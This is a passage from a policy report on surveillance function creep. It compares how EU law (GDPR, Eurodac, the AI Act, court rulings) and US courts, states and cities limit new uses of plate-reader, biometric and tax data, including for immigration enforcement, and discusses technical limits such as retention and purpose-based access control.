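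Some of the differences between missing-child alerts and immigration alerts are factual. A missing-child alert is urgent, and officers can check it by looking in the car and talking to the child. They can't see a person's immigration status, so they depend on a record that may be out of date, and a mistake could put a citizen in detention. Immigration alerts could also discourage drivers from taking a sick relative to hospital or reporting a crime. A council could investigate how often the records are wrong, how many children the alerts find and whether people begin to avoid public services. It might then change its mind about either list.

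The missing-child list can also be misused. A violent parent could report a child missing to find a partner who has fled, and the sheriff in Texas described the search for a woman after an abortion as a missing-person case. *Police surveillance is not just for emergencies, no matter what they say* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that tools permitted only for emergencies always spread to other uses, which is too strong a claim. The council should still require police to verify each report and remove the plate from the list once they find the child.

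Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information, so no study of plate readers can settle them. If every immigration record were correct, nobody avoided hospitals and each town on the network had voted for the alerts, opponents troubled only by the errors or the lack of consent would drop their objection. Others would still object because they think that overstaying a visa is too minor a wrong to justify checking every passing car, or that deporting a settled neighbour does more harm than good. Supporters may think that a law Congress has passed should be enforced whether or not a town likes it.

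Hardly anyone disputes the value of finding a missing child, so a council can reasonably approve a missing-children list with those safeguards on modest evidence. Before adding immigration records, the council also needs proof that the records are accurate, a way for people to correct them, and an open vote that covers only the town's own cameras.

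## Can European law hold data to the purpose it was collected for?

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main data protection law of the European Union (EU), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and to limit later uses to those compatible with them. A local council in Europe would have to satisfy this rule, known as purpose limitation, before adding immigration records to a car-theft hotlist.

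Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data for a new purpose in three ways. The person can consent. The organisation can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and safeguards such as encryption count in its favour. Or a law can authorise the new use, provided it is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as security or the prosecution of crime. The third way matters most for function creep, because a legislature can permit a use that would fail the compatibility test.

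Police work falls under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 4(2) lets police reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises them to and the use is necessary and proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "another purpose" broadly. In a Bulgarian case in December 2022, it held that prosecuting someone is a different purpose from investigating the offence, so prosecutors who rely on the investigators' file must meet both conditions. They usually meet them, because national criminal procedure provides the authorisation.

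### One traffic picture, three requests

Suppose a city's traffic-management camera photographs a van at a junction, and detectives investigating a hit-and-run later ask for the picture. Prosecuting a driver has little to do with managing traffic, but the city can hand the picture over because national law normally lets police demand evidence, and the GDPR accepts the investigation of crime as a reason for such a law.

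The police now hold the picture of the van under the directive. If they suspect the same van was used in a burglary, they can look at the picture again under Article 4(2). One image of one van would easily pass the proportionality test, but a request for every vehicle that passed the junction that month would be much harder to justify.

Then an immigration office asks the police for the picture, because it may show where a man with an expired visa works. Removing an overstayer is usually an administrative matter, so the police can't rely on Article 4(2). Article 9(1) bars them from using the picture outside law enforcement unless EU or national law authorises it, and the GDPR then applies to the new use. The office could ask the city directly, but it would need a similar law, because the new use would almost certainly fail the compatibility test. Drivers don't expect traffic camera pictures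 to be used for deportation, and the consequences would be very serious.

European law therefore blocks informal favours like those officers in Washington state did for ICE, but it allows a statute to authorise the same exchange if the statute is necessary and proportionate. Some countries make unlawful entry or stay a crime, which could bring the request back under the more permissive police rules.

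### How Eurodac grew

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, shows how far legislators can expand a system under these rules. It opened in January 2003 to help decide which country had to handle an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany, a match with fingerprints taken in Greece could show that Greece was responsible. Two later regulations expanded the database's scope.

| Rules | People in the database | Data | Main uses |
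|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 regulation, used from 2003 | Asylum applicants and people caught crossing the EU's external border irregularly, aged 14 or over | Fingerprints | Allocating asylum claims |
| 2013 regulation, used from 2015 | The same | Fingerprints | Also police searches for terrorism and serious crime |
| 2024 regulation, used from June 2026 | Also people found staying unlawfully, people rescued at sea and resettled refugees, from age six | Fingerprints, face images, names and copies of identity documents | Also controlling irregular immigration and identifying people for removal |

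The police can search Eurodac only under conditions that rule out using it for shoplifting. The 2013 regulation required them to try other fingerprint databases first, get approval from a separate verifying authority, and have reasonable grounds to believe that the search would substantially help a specific case. The offence generally had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

But they don't address who is in the database. If detectives find an unknown fingerprint on a weapon, they can compare it with those of asylum seekers, while most citizens have never given fingerprints to a comparable system. An asylum seeker is therefore more likely to be identified than a citizen who left the same trace. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, objected in 2012 that the European Commission had not justified singling out this group. The change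 also affected people whose fingerprints were already stored. Someone who gave fingerprints in 2012 to claim asylum could not have known that police would be able to search them three years later.

Some of the additions have reasonable justifications. Recording younger children may help officials find those who go missing or are separated from their families, and a face image can help when someone's fingerprints are damaged. Storing records of people found staying unlawfully has much less to do with allocating asylum claims. Under the 2013 rules, a country could compare such a person's fingerprints with the database but not store them there. The EU now keeps them for five years.

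Eurodac expanded openly by this report's definition, because EU legislators published and debated each regulation and had the authority to adopt it. Purpose limitation did little to constrain the expansion because each new regulation listed its own purposes. Since 12 June 2026, people who enter the EU irregularly have undergone identity and security checks of up to seven days, during which officials record their faces and fingerprints, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU's landmark asylum reform takes effect* (2026).

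### Six databases behind one search

The EU is also connecting Eurodac to five other databases under two 2019 regulations, known as the interoperability rules. These databases cover visa applications, travellers' entries and exits, travel authorisations, criminal convictions of non-EU citizens, and alerts about wanted or missing people and stolen objects. The EU is introducing the connections in stages.

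A search portal sends one query to several systems. A shared matching service compares fingerprints and faces across them. A common repository holds identity details from every database except the alerts database, and another program looks for people who appear under more than one name.

Officially, each database keeps its own purpose and access rules. An officer investigating a serious crime can check whether the common repository has records on a person, and learns only which databases hold them. To read a record, the officer must apply under the rules of that database. But the first result already reveals information about the person, because a match in Eurodac, for example, means they have probably sought asylum or entered irregularly.

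The rules also create a new use, which each country can choose to adopt. Police may search the repository with the fingerprints or face of someone they have stopped, for example if the person has no identity document or shows one that officers doubt is genuine. This is fairly close to what ICE does with Mobile Fortify, since police identify visitors in the street using records those visitors provided to cross a border. The European version is narrower because the search may only establish identity, and a national law must first set out the purposes and procedures.

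Foreign agencies may also gain access to some national records. *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms* (Kimery, 2026) describes a proposed framework under which US authorities and participating EU countries could query each other's national information systems. European rules can restrict which data leave a country, but a European regulator would have little control over how an American agency uses the information it receives.

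### A court limits the use of passenger data

The Court of Justice has set firmer limits on the use of airline booking records. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send these records to national police units, which screen passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Belgium passed a broader law that also covered other transport, such as trains and buses, and included border control and combating illegal immigration among its aims. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law.

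In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it so strictly that many national systems no longer complied. Countries could use the records only for the purposes listed in the directive, and could use them against serious crimes only if those crimes had at least an indirect link to air travel. Belgium could not use the system for journeys within the EU to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. Without a real terrorist threat, it could screen flights inside the EU only on selected routes or at selected airports.

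The directive allowed police units to keep every passenger's records for five years, but the Court limited this to six months unless objective evidence linked the passenger to a relevant risk. It also prohibited self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review.

The ruling on Belgium is probably the best European example of a court stopping the use of data from being extended to immigration control. The judges could do so partly because the directive contained a closed list of purposes against which they could check Belgium's uses. Judges have less basis for stopping such an extension with Eurodac, because legislators included immigration control in its list of purposes.

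However, the ruling came six years after the directive, and police units had been screening passengers in the meantime. The Court didn't end the collection of records on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. It ruled only because a campaign group had sued and a Belgian court had referred questions to it. A national court can go further. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, although parliament had approved it. The judges found that the system was too opaque and violated the right to private life.

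### Live and later face searches under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some uses of facial recognition directly, whatever the original purpose of the photographs. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
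- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even under an exception to the ban, police may look only for specific people, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any exception.

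The rules for later searches are looser. Article 26(10) requires police who use recorded footage to search for a suspect to get approval beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exception probably covers the most common search, in which a detective tries to identify someone recorded by a shop's camera. The Act would still forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

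These rules for later searches were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The ban on live use has applied since February 2025, but as of December 2026 the Act's safeguards for later searches do not yet apply. Police must still comply with the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

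The ban on live facial recognition has another gap because it covers only law enforcement. Scanning a crowd for people who have overstayed their visas, as Britain's immigration authorities now plan to do, might fall outside the ban if a member state treated overstaying as an administrative matter. The GDPR would still require a specific legal basis for processing the faces.

The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. This ban is aimed at companies like Clearview AI, and it doesn't stop a government from building a police face database from photographs it already holds for identity cards.

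### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary has such a gallery. Its facial image register contains embeddings made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs, and from criminal and asylum records, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, an analysis by digital-rights and civil-liberties campaigners Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues.

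On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party and its allies, prohibited assemblies that breached a 2021 ban on showing minors content about homosexuality or gender transition. The main target was Budapest Pride. Parliament made attending a prohibited assembly a petty offence and changed the rules on face matching. Police could previously use automated matching for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. From 15 April they could use it for any petty offence, in theory including jaywalking. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee explains this expansion in *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for repealing the changes.

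Hungary's parliament passed the package within 24 hours and without public consultation. It's still hard to call this function creep, because legislators knew what they were approving and Orbán's government wanted people to notice. A rule that only requires a legislature's approval gives no protection when the legislature is trying to deter a protest.

The AI Act goes further, and attending a banned march fits none of the three exceptions to its prohibition. Hungary could argue that petty offences aren't crimes, so policing them isn't law enforcement as the Act defines it. Simon and colleagues answer that Hungary's own data protection law treats these procedures as law enforcement, and that the Court of Justice considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its classification in national law. This seems right, since otherwise a government could escape the prohibition by reclassifying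 an offence.

The harder issue is whether the searches are live. The Act counts a search made after a short delay as live, and the Commission's guidelines do so unless the person has probably left the scene. Simon and colleagues believe that police can film a march, send a still image directly to the forensic institute's system and receive the five closest matches while the march is still going on, which would break the ban. But they inferred this from the legislation and had asked the police to confirm it. If officers searched the same footage a week later, the search would no longer count as live, and the AI Act's rules on such later searches won't apply for another year.

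Whenever the search takes place, an officer has to decide which of the five candidates, if any, was the marcher and may face a fine.

*Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, a page by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigned against the changes, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. Their presence doesn't prove that police identified anyone. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people marched in Budapest despite the ban, though nobody knows how many others stayed away. The authorities then announced that they would not fine participants, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026), but opened a criminal investigation into the city's mayor.

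More than 40 organisations asked the European Commission to investigate whether the law violated the AI Act. A year later, ECNL wrote that Hungary's use of facial recognition "remains unchallenged". On 21 April 2026, however, the Court of Justice ruled that the content ban behind the prohibition on assemblies violated EU law, including the Union's founding values. By then Hungarians had elected a new government, which let Pride go ahead without restrictions. Parliament repealed the content ban on 13 October, and the authorities dropped the proceedings against Pride organisers, according to Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*.

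The face-matching rule may have stayed in force after its original purpose ended. It was still in force in June, when civil groups asked the new government to withdraw it, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported. Robson mentions no change to it in October. If it remains, police can still use automated face matching for any petty offence, including those unrelated to assemblies. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners want parliament to restore the earlier limits immediately and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify face matching.

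### Glukhin v. Russia

A Hungarian marcher could also rely on a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The case began in August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

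Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used facial recognition. The Strasbourg judges accepted that they had, partly because Russia offered no other explanation for how officers found him so quickly and because Russian law didn't require police to record such searches. This part of the ruling is valuable because secret searches would be almost impossible to challenge if courts demanded proof that only the police could provide.

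In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It found that using such intrusive technology was not necessary in a democratic society, because his protest was peaceful and his offence minor. The judges also found that using facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, but they didn't reject its use against serious crime.

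The facts resemble Hungary's plan to identify peaceful marchers for a petty offence. The dispute over timing does not arise, because the case concerned both a search of published pictures and live cameras. EU judges must protect the privacy rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights at least as strongly as the Convention does. The victory had little practical effect for Russians. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in 2022, and Moscow's police kept using the metro's cameras to detain people.

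### What a legislature can still approve

European law is most effective against officials who act without a legal basis. A city can't give its traffic pictures to an immigration office just because someone asks, and a member state can't add immigration control to the closed list of uses for passenger records. Police can't scan a crowd live for petty offenders even if their national parliament allows it, because the AI Act overrides national law. Only the EU's legislators can change that ban.

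Most of the large expansions face no such prohibition. Opening Eurodac to the police, adding six-year-olds' faces to it and letting officers use border records for street identity checks all required legislation, which the EU passed. The same applies to a national police gallery built from identity photographs. Courts can still reject such laws as disproportionate, but the 2022 ruling suggests they prefer narrowing a system to closing it.

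Enforcement is weakest where the state breaks the rules. The AI Act lets each country decide how far regulators may fine its public authorities. The Commission can take a government to court, but campaigners can only ask it to. Individuals can sue, though a protester may never find out that police ran a search on their face. Danish police largely worked around their regulator's objection to storing every number plate. A regulator with the power to inspect the search logs and order the cameras switched off would have been harder to ignore.

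## Can US courts, states and cities limit new uses?

The United States has no general rule like the GDPR's purpose limitation. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of records, such as medical files, credit reports and tax returns. No such law covers a town's plate records, so police can generally search them for any lawful purpose unless the state or town council has limited their use.

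The nearest federal equivalent to purpose limitation is the Privacy Act of 1974. It bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent, with exceptions that include "routine use". The Act defines this as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. But each agency writes its own list of routine uses. It must publish the list in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comments, but it doesn't need outside approval. If someone sues, a court can later reject a use as incompatible.

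The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most of the people ICE is looking for. It doesn't bind local police or companies such as Flock. It lets an agency share records with employees who need them for their work. DHS treats itself as one agency for this purpose, so CBP can give travellers' photographs to ICE without relying on the Act's "routine use" exception.

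### Tax records and ICE

Tax records have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code makes them confidential unless Congress has written an exception, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't create one by publishing a notice. One exception lets agencies request records when investigating crimes unrelated to tax. The agency must first give the IRS the name and address of the person whose records it wants, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains. This limits requests to people the agency has already identified, so it can't look someone up in tax records just because it has their name.

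In 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with ICE under this exception. That summer ICE requested records on about 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only 47,289 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, and an IRS official admitted that the agency had released some data by mistake. In February 2026 a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", in about nine out of ten matches, by answering incomplete requests from ICE.

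Two lawsuits over the arrangement reached the D.C. Circuit appeals court and ended differently. In the first, immigrant groups challenged the agreement itself. The court ruled for the government in February 2026 because the tax code lets the IRS respond to "a complete request from the proper party", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the second, a taxpayers' group and its allies challenged how the agencies had carried out the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that the government's own lawyer agreed this didn't comply with section 6103.

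In September the appeals court upheld an order blocking the IRS's data exchange with ICE. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges objected to software processing the requests in bulk, without individual review, and called this a "dramatic change in agency policy". The IRS must also notify the trial court before it releases any taxpayer data it considers lawful to share.

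This is a rare case in which an American court stopped agencies from linking a civil database to immigration enforcement. The plaintiffs had also sued under the Privacy Act, but the appeals court objected mainly that the exchange broke the tax code. Congress had written a precise condition, and the judges could check whether the agencies had met it. The judges could do little for people whose addresses ICE already had, and acknowledged that such disclosures are probably difficult or impossible to remedy.

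### When looking up a location becomes a search

The Constitution might limit the use of plate records even where no statute does. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But looking at information usually counts as a search only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that someone driving on public roads has no such expectation about a journey from one place to another.

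In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", which a long enough record can reveal.

Three years later, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance. Baltimore police had hired a company whose planes photographed about 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as blurred dots, but an officer could follow a dot to a house and identify the person. A narrow majority ruled that police needed a warrant to use the stored images.

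Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, hoped that this reasoning would also cover their city's 176 Flock cameras, but they lost in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia on 27 January 2026 (*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, 2026). The judge accepted that plate readers could become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution, but concluded that Norfolk's had not yet done so. The cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. On days when they recorded a plaintiff's car more than once, the average gap between sightings was about 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles, even though both plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers whom the system recorded most often.

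In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Kyle*. A sheriff's deputy had looked up a car because it had California plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he listed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation and had no evidence of a crime. Hill excluded the evidence, ruling that the deputy had carried out a search.

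| Case | Location records | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, phone masts | About 101 a day | 127 days | Yes |
| Baltimore, aircraft | All outdoor movement while the planes were filming | 45 days | Yes |
| Norfolk, plate readers | 2 to 3 a day | 21 days | No |
| *Kyle*, plate readers | More than 50 in total | A month | Yes |

The Norfolk and Oklahoma judges disagreed because the Oklahoma sightings came from several states and Judge Hill ruled on them after a new Supreme Court decision. One network didn't record much more than the other. At two to three sightings a day, a search of Norfolk's 21 days of records would find 42 to 63 sightings of one of the plaintiffs' cars, about as many as the Oklahoma deputy found.

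In that decision, *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court held in June that police had carried out a search by obtaining a few hours of a phone's location history from Google, "even though for only a limited time" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* argues that the ruling doesn't affect plate readers, which see a car only where there is a camera and can't follow a person indoors. That is a real difference, but *Chatrie* weakens the argument that a record must cover a long period to be private.

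### What a driver would have to prove

Under the Norfolk ruling, a driver who wants a court to require a warrant would have to prove three things.

1. The records reveal all or nearly all of the car's movements, including where trips begin and end. Evidence of a single route, or of visits to one church, is not enough.
2. The plate readers themselves reveal this. If police also have to follow the car, watch the driver's home or collect doorbell videos, that work doesn't count towards the total.
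3. The cameras can do this now. A court won't rule on what a larger network might reveal.

It would also help the driver to show that police had looked up the plate. The city argued that photographs reveal no one's movements unless someone looks at them. The judge thought this argument would defeat the plaintiffs' case if he accepted it, but he didn't have to decide. He also said that cameras at one street corner after another might change the result.

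The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with how police use these systems, because a few sightings become revealing when they are linked to other data. EPIC (2026) told the Fourth Circuit that police can combine plate records with other data to infer people's identities and private lives. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) set out the plaintiffs' case to the same court in April, and the appeal was still pending in late November. *Chatrie* reversed one of the Fourth Circuit's decisions, so that court's judges may be more receptive to the plaintiffs' case than the Norfolk judge was.

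Under Hill's approach, a driver would need to show only that police retrieved about a month of the car's locations without a warrant. Most judges have not gone that far. In November, Alabama judge Bill Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and described the records as snapshots, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. The title of Tokson (2026), *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, is therefore too optimistic. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, thinks courts can coherently treat such lookups as searches either always or never, according to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. He warns that if the answer depended on the number of cameras, police could stay just below the limit.

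A warrant requirement would stop most searches that police run as favours for ICE, because judges can't issue criminal warrants for purely civil immigration cases. But it probably wouldn't affect hotlists, which alert police to a single sighting. Immigrants also have less protection after an illegal search. Criminal courts can exclude the evidence, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that immigration judges generally don't have to.

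If plate lookups aren't searches, the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict officers' reasons for them. Norfolk officers used the city's database to look for a stolen pet and for "protestor identification", according to *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), a Crow's Nest newsletter summarising a report on the appeal. Only a statute or a local rule would prohibit such uses.

### State plate-reader laws

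State legislatures can set purposes directly, and several have done so for plate readers.

| State | Purposes | Sharing outside the state | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Checking plates against lists of wanted vehicles | No transmission of plates that don't match | 3 minutes, unless the plate matches |
| Virginia (2025) | Suspected crimes, missing or endangered people, and certain hotlist alerts | Banned | 21 days |
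| Washington (2026) | Listed policing purposes; no immigration enforcement | Banned for immigration enforcement | 21 days |
| Illinois (2024) | No investigations of immigration status or lawful abortions | Only after a written promise to respect these bans | No general limit |
| California (2016) | Each agency sets its own | Banned, according to the attorney general | No general limit for local police |

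New Hampshire's law is the most protective because it leaves almost nothing to reuse. Officers can still find a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where it was last week. The drawback is that a detective who learns of a murder two days later will have no record of the killer's car. Virginia allows a longer retention period but limits the reasons for a search. Its law would have prohibited the Oklahoma deputy's search, since an out-of-state plate isn't grounds for suspecting a crime.

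The states also differ in how they deal with misuse. Virginia requires audits and makes deliberate misuse a crime. California requires agencies to log searches and lets people sue for at least $2,500 if a violation harms them, but drivers rarely learn that someone has looked up their plates. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made California police delete most plate records within 60 days.

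Even when rules are clear, someone has to check that agencies follow them. Nine Virginia agencies kept sharing data with federal agencies after the ban. Illinois secretary of state Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of police departments and announced in August 2025 that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois plate data, in breach of state law. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes across the country, so the Illinois audit helped to end Border Patrol's direct access in other states too.

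California has relied more on the courts. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told police in 2023 that the law prohibits sharing license plate data with agencies in other states. El Cajon, a city near San Diego, kept sharing it, and Bonta sued the city in October 2025. The lawsuit put pressure on a police department that openly disagreed with him, but lawsuits do little to stop sharing that nobody has noticed.

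Police in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, audited their Flock system and found that federal agencies could search one camera for several months in 2024 through a nationwide setting. A statewide setting had opened most of the other cameras to California agencies that the department had never approved. The police chief said the department had not authorised either setting and switched off all 30 cameras in February 2026. The city council then ended the contract. California's ban on out-of-state sharing was in force throughout, but it didn't prevent sharing through a setting that the police didn't know about.

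### Requiring a vote before a new use

About two dozen American cities and counties have adopted surveillance ordinances, many based on a model law from the ACLU. Typically, a department must publish a policy and an impact report, and the council must vote before the department buys a surveillance technology or uses an existing one in a new way. The vote on new uses is aimed at function creep, because it requires a public decision even when the new use only involves changing a system's settings.

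The ordinances require councils to make a decision but leave them free to approve. In December 2025 Oakland's council approved a new Flock contract against the advice of its privacy commission. That was an open expansion by this report's definition, and residents who dislike it know the council is responsible. San Diego's council used its annual review to end police access to plate readers and street-light cameras. New York's law is weaker because it requires the police to publish policies but gives the city council no vote.

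Officers can also avoid a local ban by asking a colleague at another agency to run the search. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had since asked outside agencies for face searches at least five times, without getting a match. An ordinance can forbid such requests, but a city council will rarely learn of them.

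### What happens when a city cancels

A city can also limit new uses in its contract with the supplier. Useful terms would require the city's written approval before the company adds a feature or a new kind of user, and would guarantee the city access to full search logs. Without such terms, officials may depend on the supplier's goodwill. When a resident asked the police chief at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how the college's plate data was shared, he passed the question to Flock. The company replied days later with scripted talking points that didn't directly answer it, according to *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026).

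The contract should also cover what happens when it ends. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract in August 2025 after the state's audit. Flock took down cameras and then put some back without the city's permission, so Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter. Other shutdowns can be faster. According to an October 2026 headline listed by the Institute for Justice, data from the cameras in Alexandria would be turned off within 48 hours.

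Ludwig (2026) reported in July that at least 82 jurisdictions had cancelled plate-reader contracts or taken cameras down. On 10 November Tokson reported that more than 80 cities had cancelled or declined to renew. Later that month Crow's Nest cited a count of more than 100 local governments by DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps and opposes the cameras. DeFlock's count is higher partly because it includes places that only paused their contracts. Flock has more than 5,000 law enforcement customers, so 100 departures would be about 2% of them.

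These counts don't record what cities did next, and some changed supplier. Denver announced in early 2026 that it would replace Flock with Axon, the company that makes Tasers. Switching takes a city's cameras out of Flock's network, but the new ones also record every passing car, and Axon could add sharing features of its own. The change does very little for a council that objected to the records themselves, and a council that objected to the sharing would still need to put limits in the new contract.

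### Stopping data or only disclosing it

The court order on tax records, San Diego's vote and Mountain View's shutdown all stopped data from reaching new users. In each case, somebody knew about the connection and had the authority to cut it. That knowledge usually came from audits or public records, which can't stop data sharing by themselves. Danville's search log revealed thousands of immigration searches, and Mountain View's police found the open settings only because they ran an audit. Audits and public records are therefore useful mainly where a council, court or state official will act on them.

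Nearly all of these interventions came after the new use had begun, and none could take back what an outside agency had already seen. Short retention periods limit new uses before they begin. If ICE asks New Hampshire's police for records of last month's journeys, they have almost nothing to send, even if the officer handling the request wants to help.

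## Can limits on purpose be built into the technology?

The shorter a retention limit is, the more it restricts new uses. For example, suppose a licence plate reader records 10,000 plates a day.

| Retention period | Records held from one camera | What detectives can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | Look for cars near a burglary that a family discovered after a two-week holiday, or trace a driver's routine over a month |
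| 7 days | 70,000 | Look for cars near a crime that somebody reported within the week, or trace a week's journeys |
| 3 minutes | About 21 | Look for a car that has just passed |

Deleting records after three minutes doesn't stop live alerts, because the software compares each plate with the hotlist as soon as the camera reads it. The ACLU of South Dakota points out that this takes seconds. New Hampshire's three-minute rule lets police keep a record longer if, for example, the alert leads to an arrest. A retention limit restricts searches of past records but not additions to the hotlist. If a town deleted its records after three minutes but had no rule about hotlists, its police could still select ICE's hotlist and receive the alerts.

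A law can also stop a camera from collecting certain data. New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* requires plate readers to be incapable of photographing the people in a car, so police can't later run face searches on the pictures.

In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Langley (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that over 90% of searches without a full plate number happen within a week. A Flock statement quoted by the ACLU (2026) gives roughly the same share for all searches. If that figure is right, the shorter period would not affect most police searches, but the rest may include some of the most serious cases.

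The new default will affect fewer drivers than it might seem, because existing customers keep their current retention periods and any customer can choose a longer one. A new feature called Evidence Mode lets detectives keep records beyond the limit by linking them to a case. The ACLU says the feature's effect depends on whether it keeps only the records that police consider evidence or everything a search returns. A search for white vans could return thousands of records, nearly all of them about people with no connection to the case.

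### Limits on access

An operator that keeps records can still make them hard for outsiders to search, most simply by storing them separately. If each town kept its plate records on its own server instead of in Flock's central database, someone would have to build a connection before outsiders could search them, which is much harder to do by accident than changing a setting.

A system can also answer a question without releasing the underlying records. The EU's common identity repository does this when it shows an officer only which databases hold a match. *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for connected cars, in which an app can receive the result of a calculation but not the raw data. A plate reader system could likewise confirm that a car had passed one of a town's cameras that afternoon without revealing which one. But the operator would have to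 limit the number of questions. In a town with 25 cameras, 600 yes-or-no questions, one for each camera and hour, would reveal which cameras had seen the car in each hour of the day.

Access permissions can depend on purpose as well as on rank or employer. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee et al., 2025) explains that ordinary access control considers who wants the data, which data they want and what action they want to perform on it. Purpose-based access control also considers why they want it. A detective might be allowed to search plate records to find a stolen car but not to vet a job applicant.

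Ordinary access control makes this check once, just before releasing the data, and cannot control what the detective does next. Usage control keeps checking while the detective uses the data, and can withdraw permission if circumstances change, for example when a case closes.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also built a system that applies the GDPR's rules on purpose automatically. Privacy experts first have to enter their judgements, such as whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. These judgements expire periodically, so the experts have to review them. Relying on experts is sensible, because compatibility depends on circumstances that a program can't find in a database, but the system will also apply any mistaken judgements they enter.

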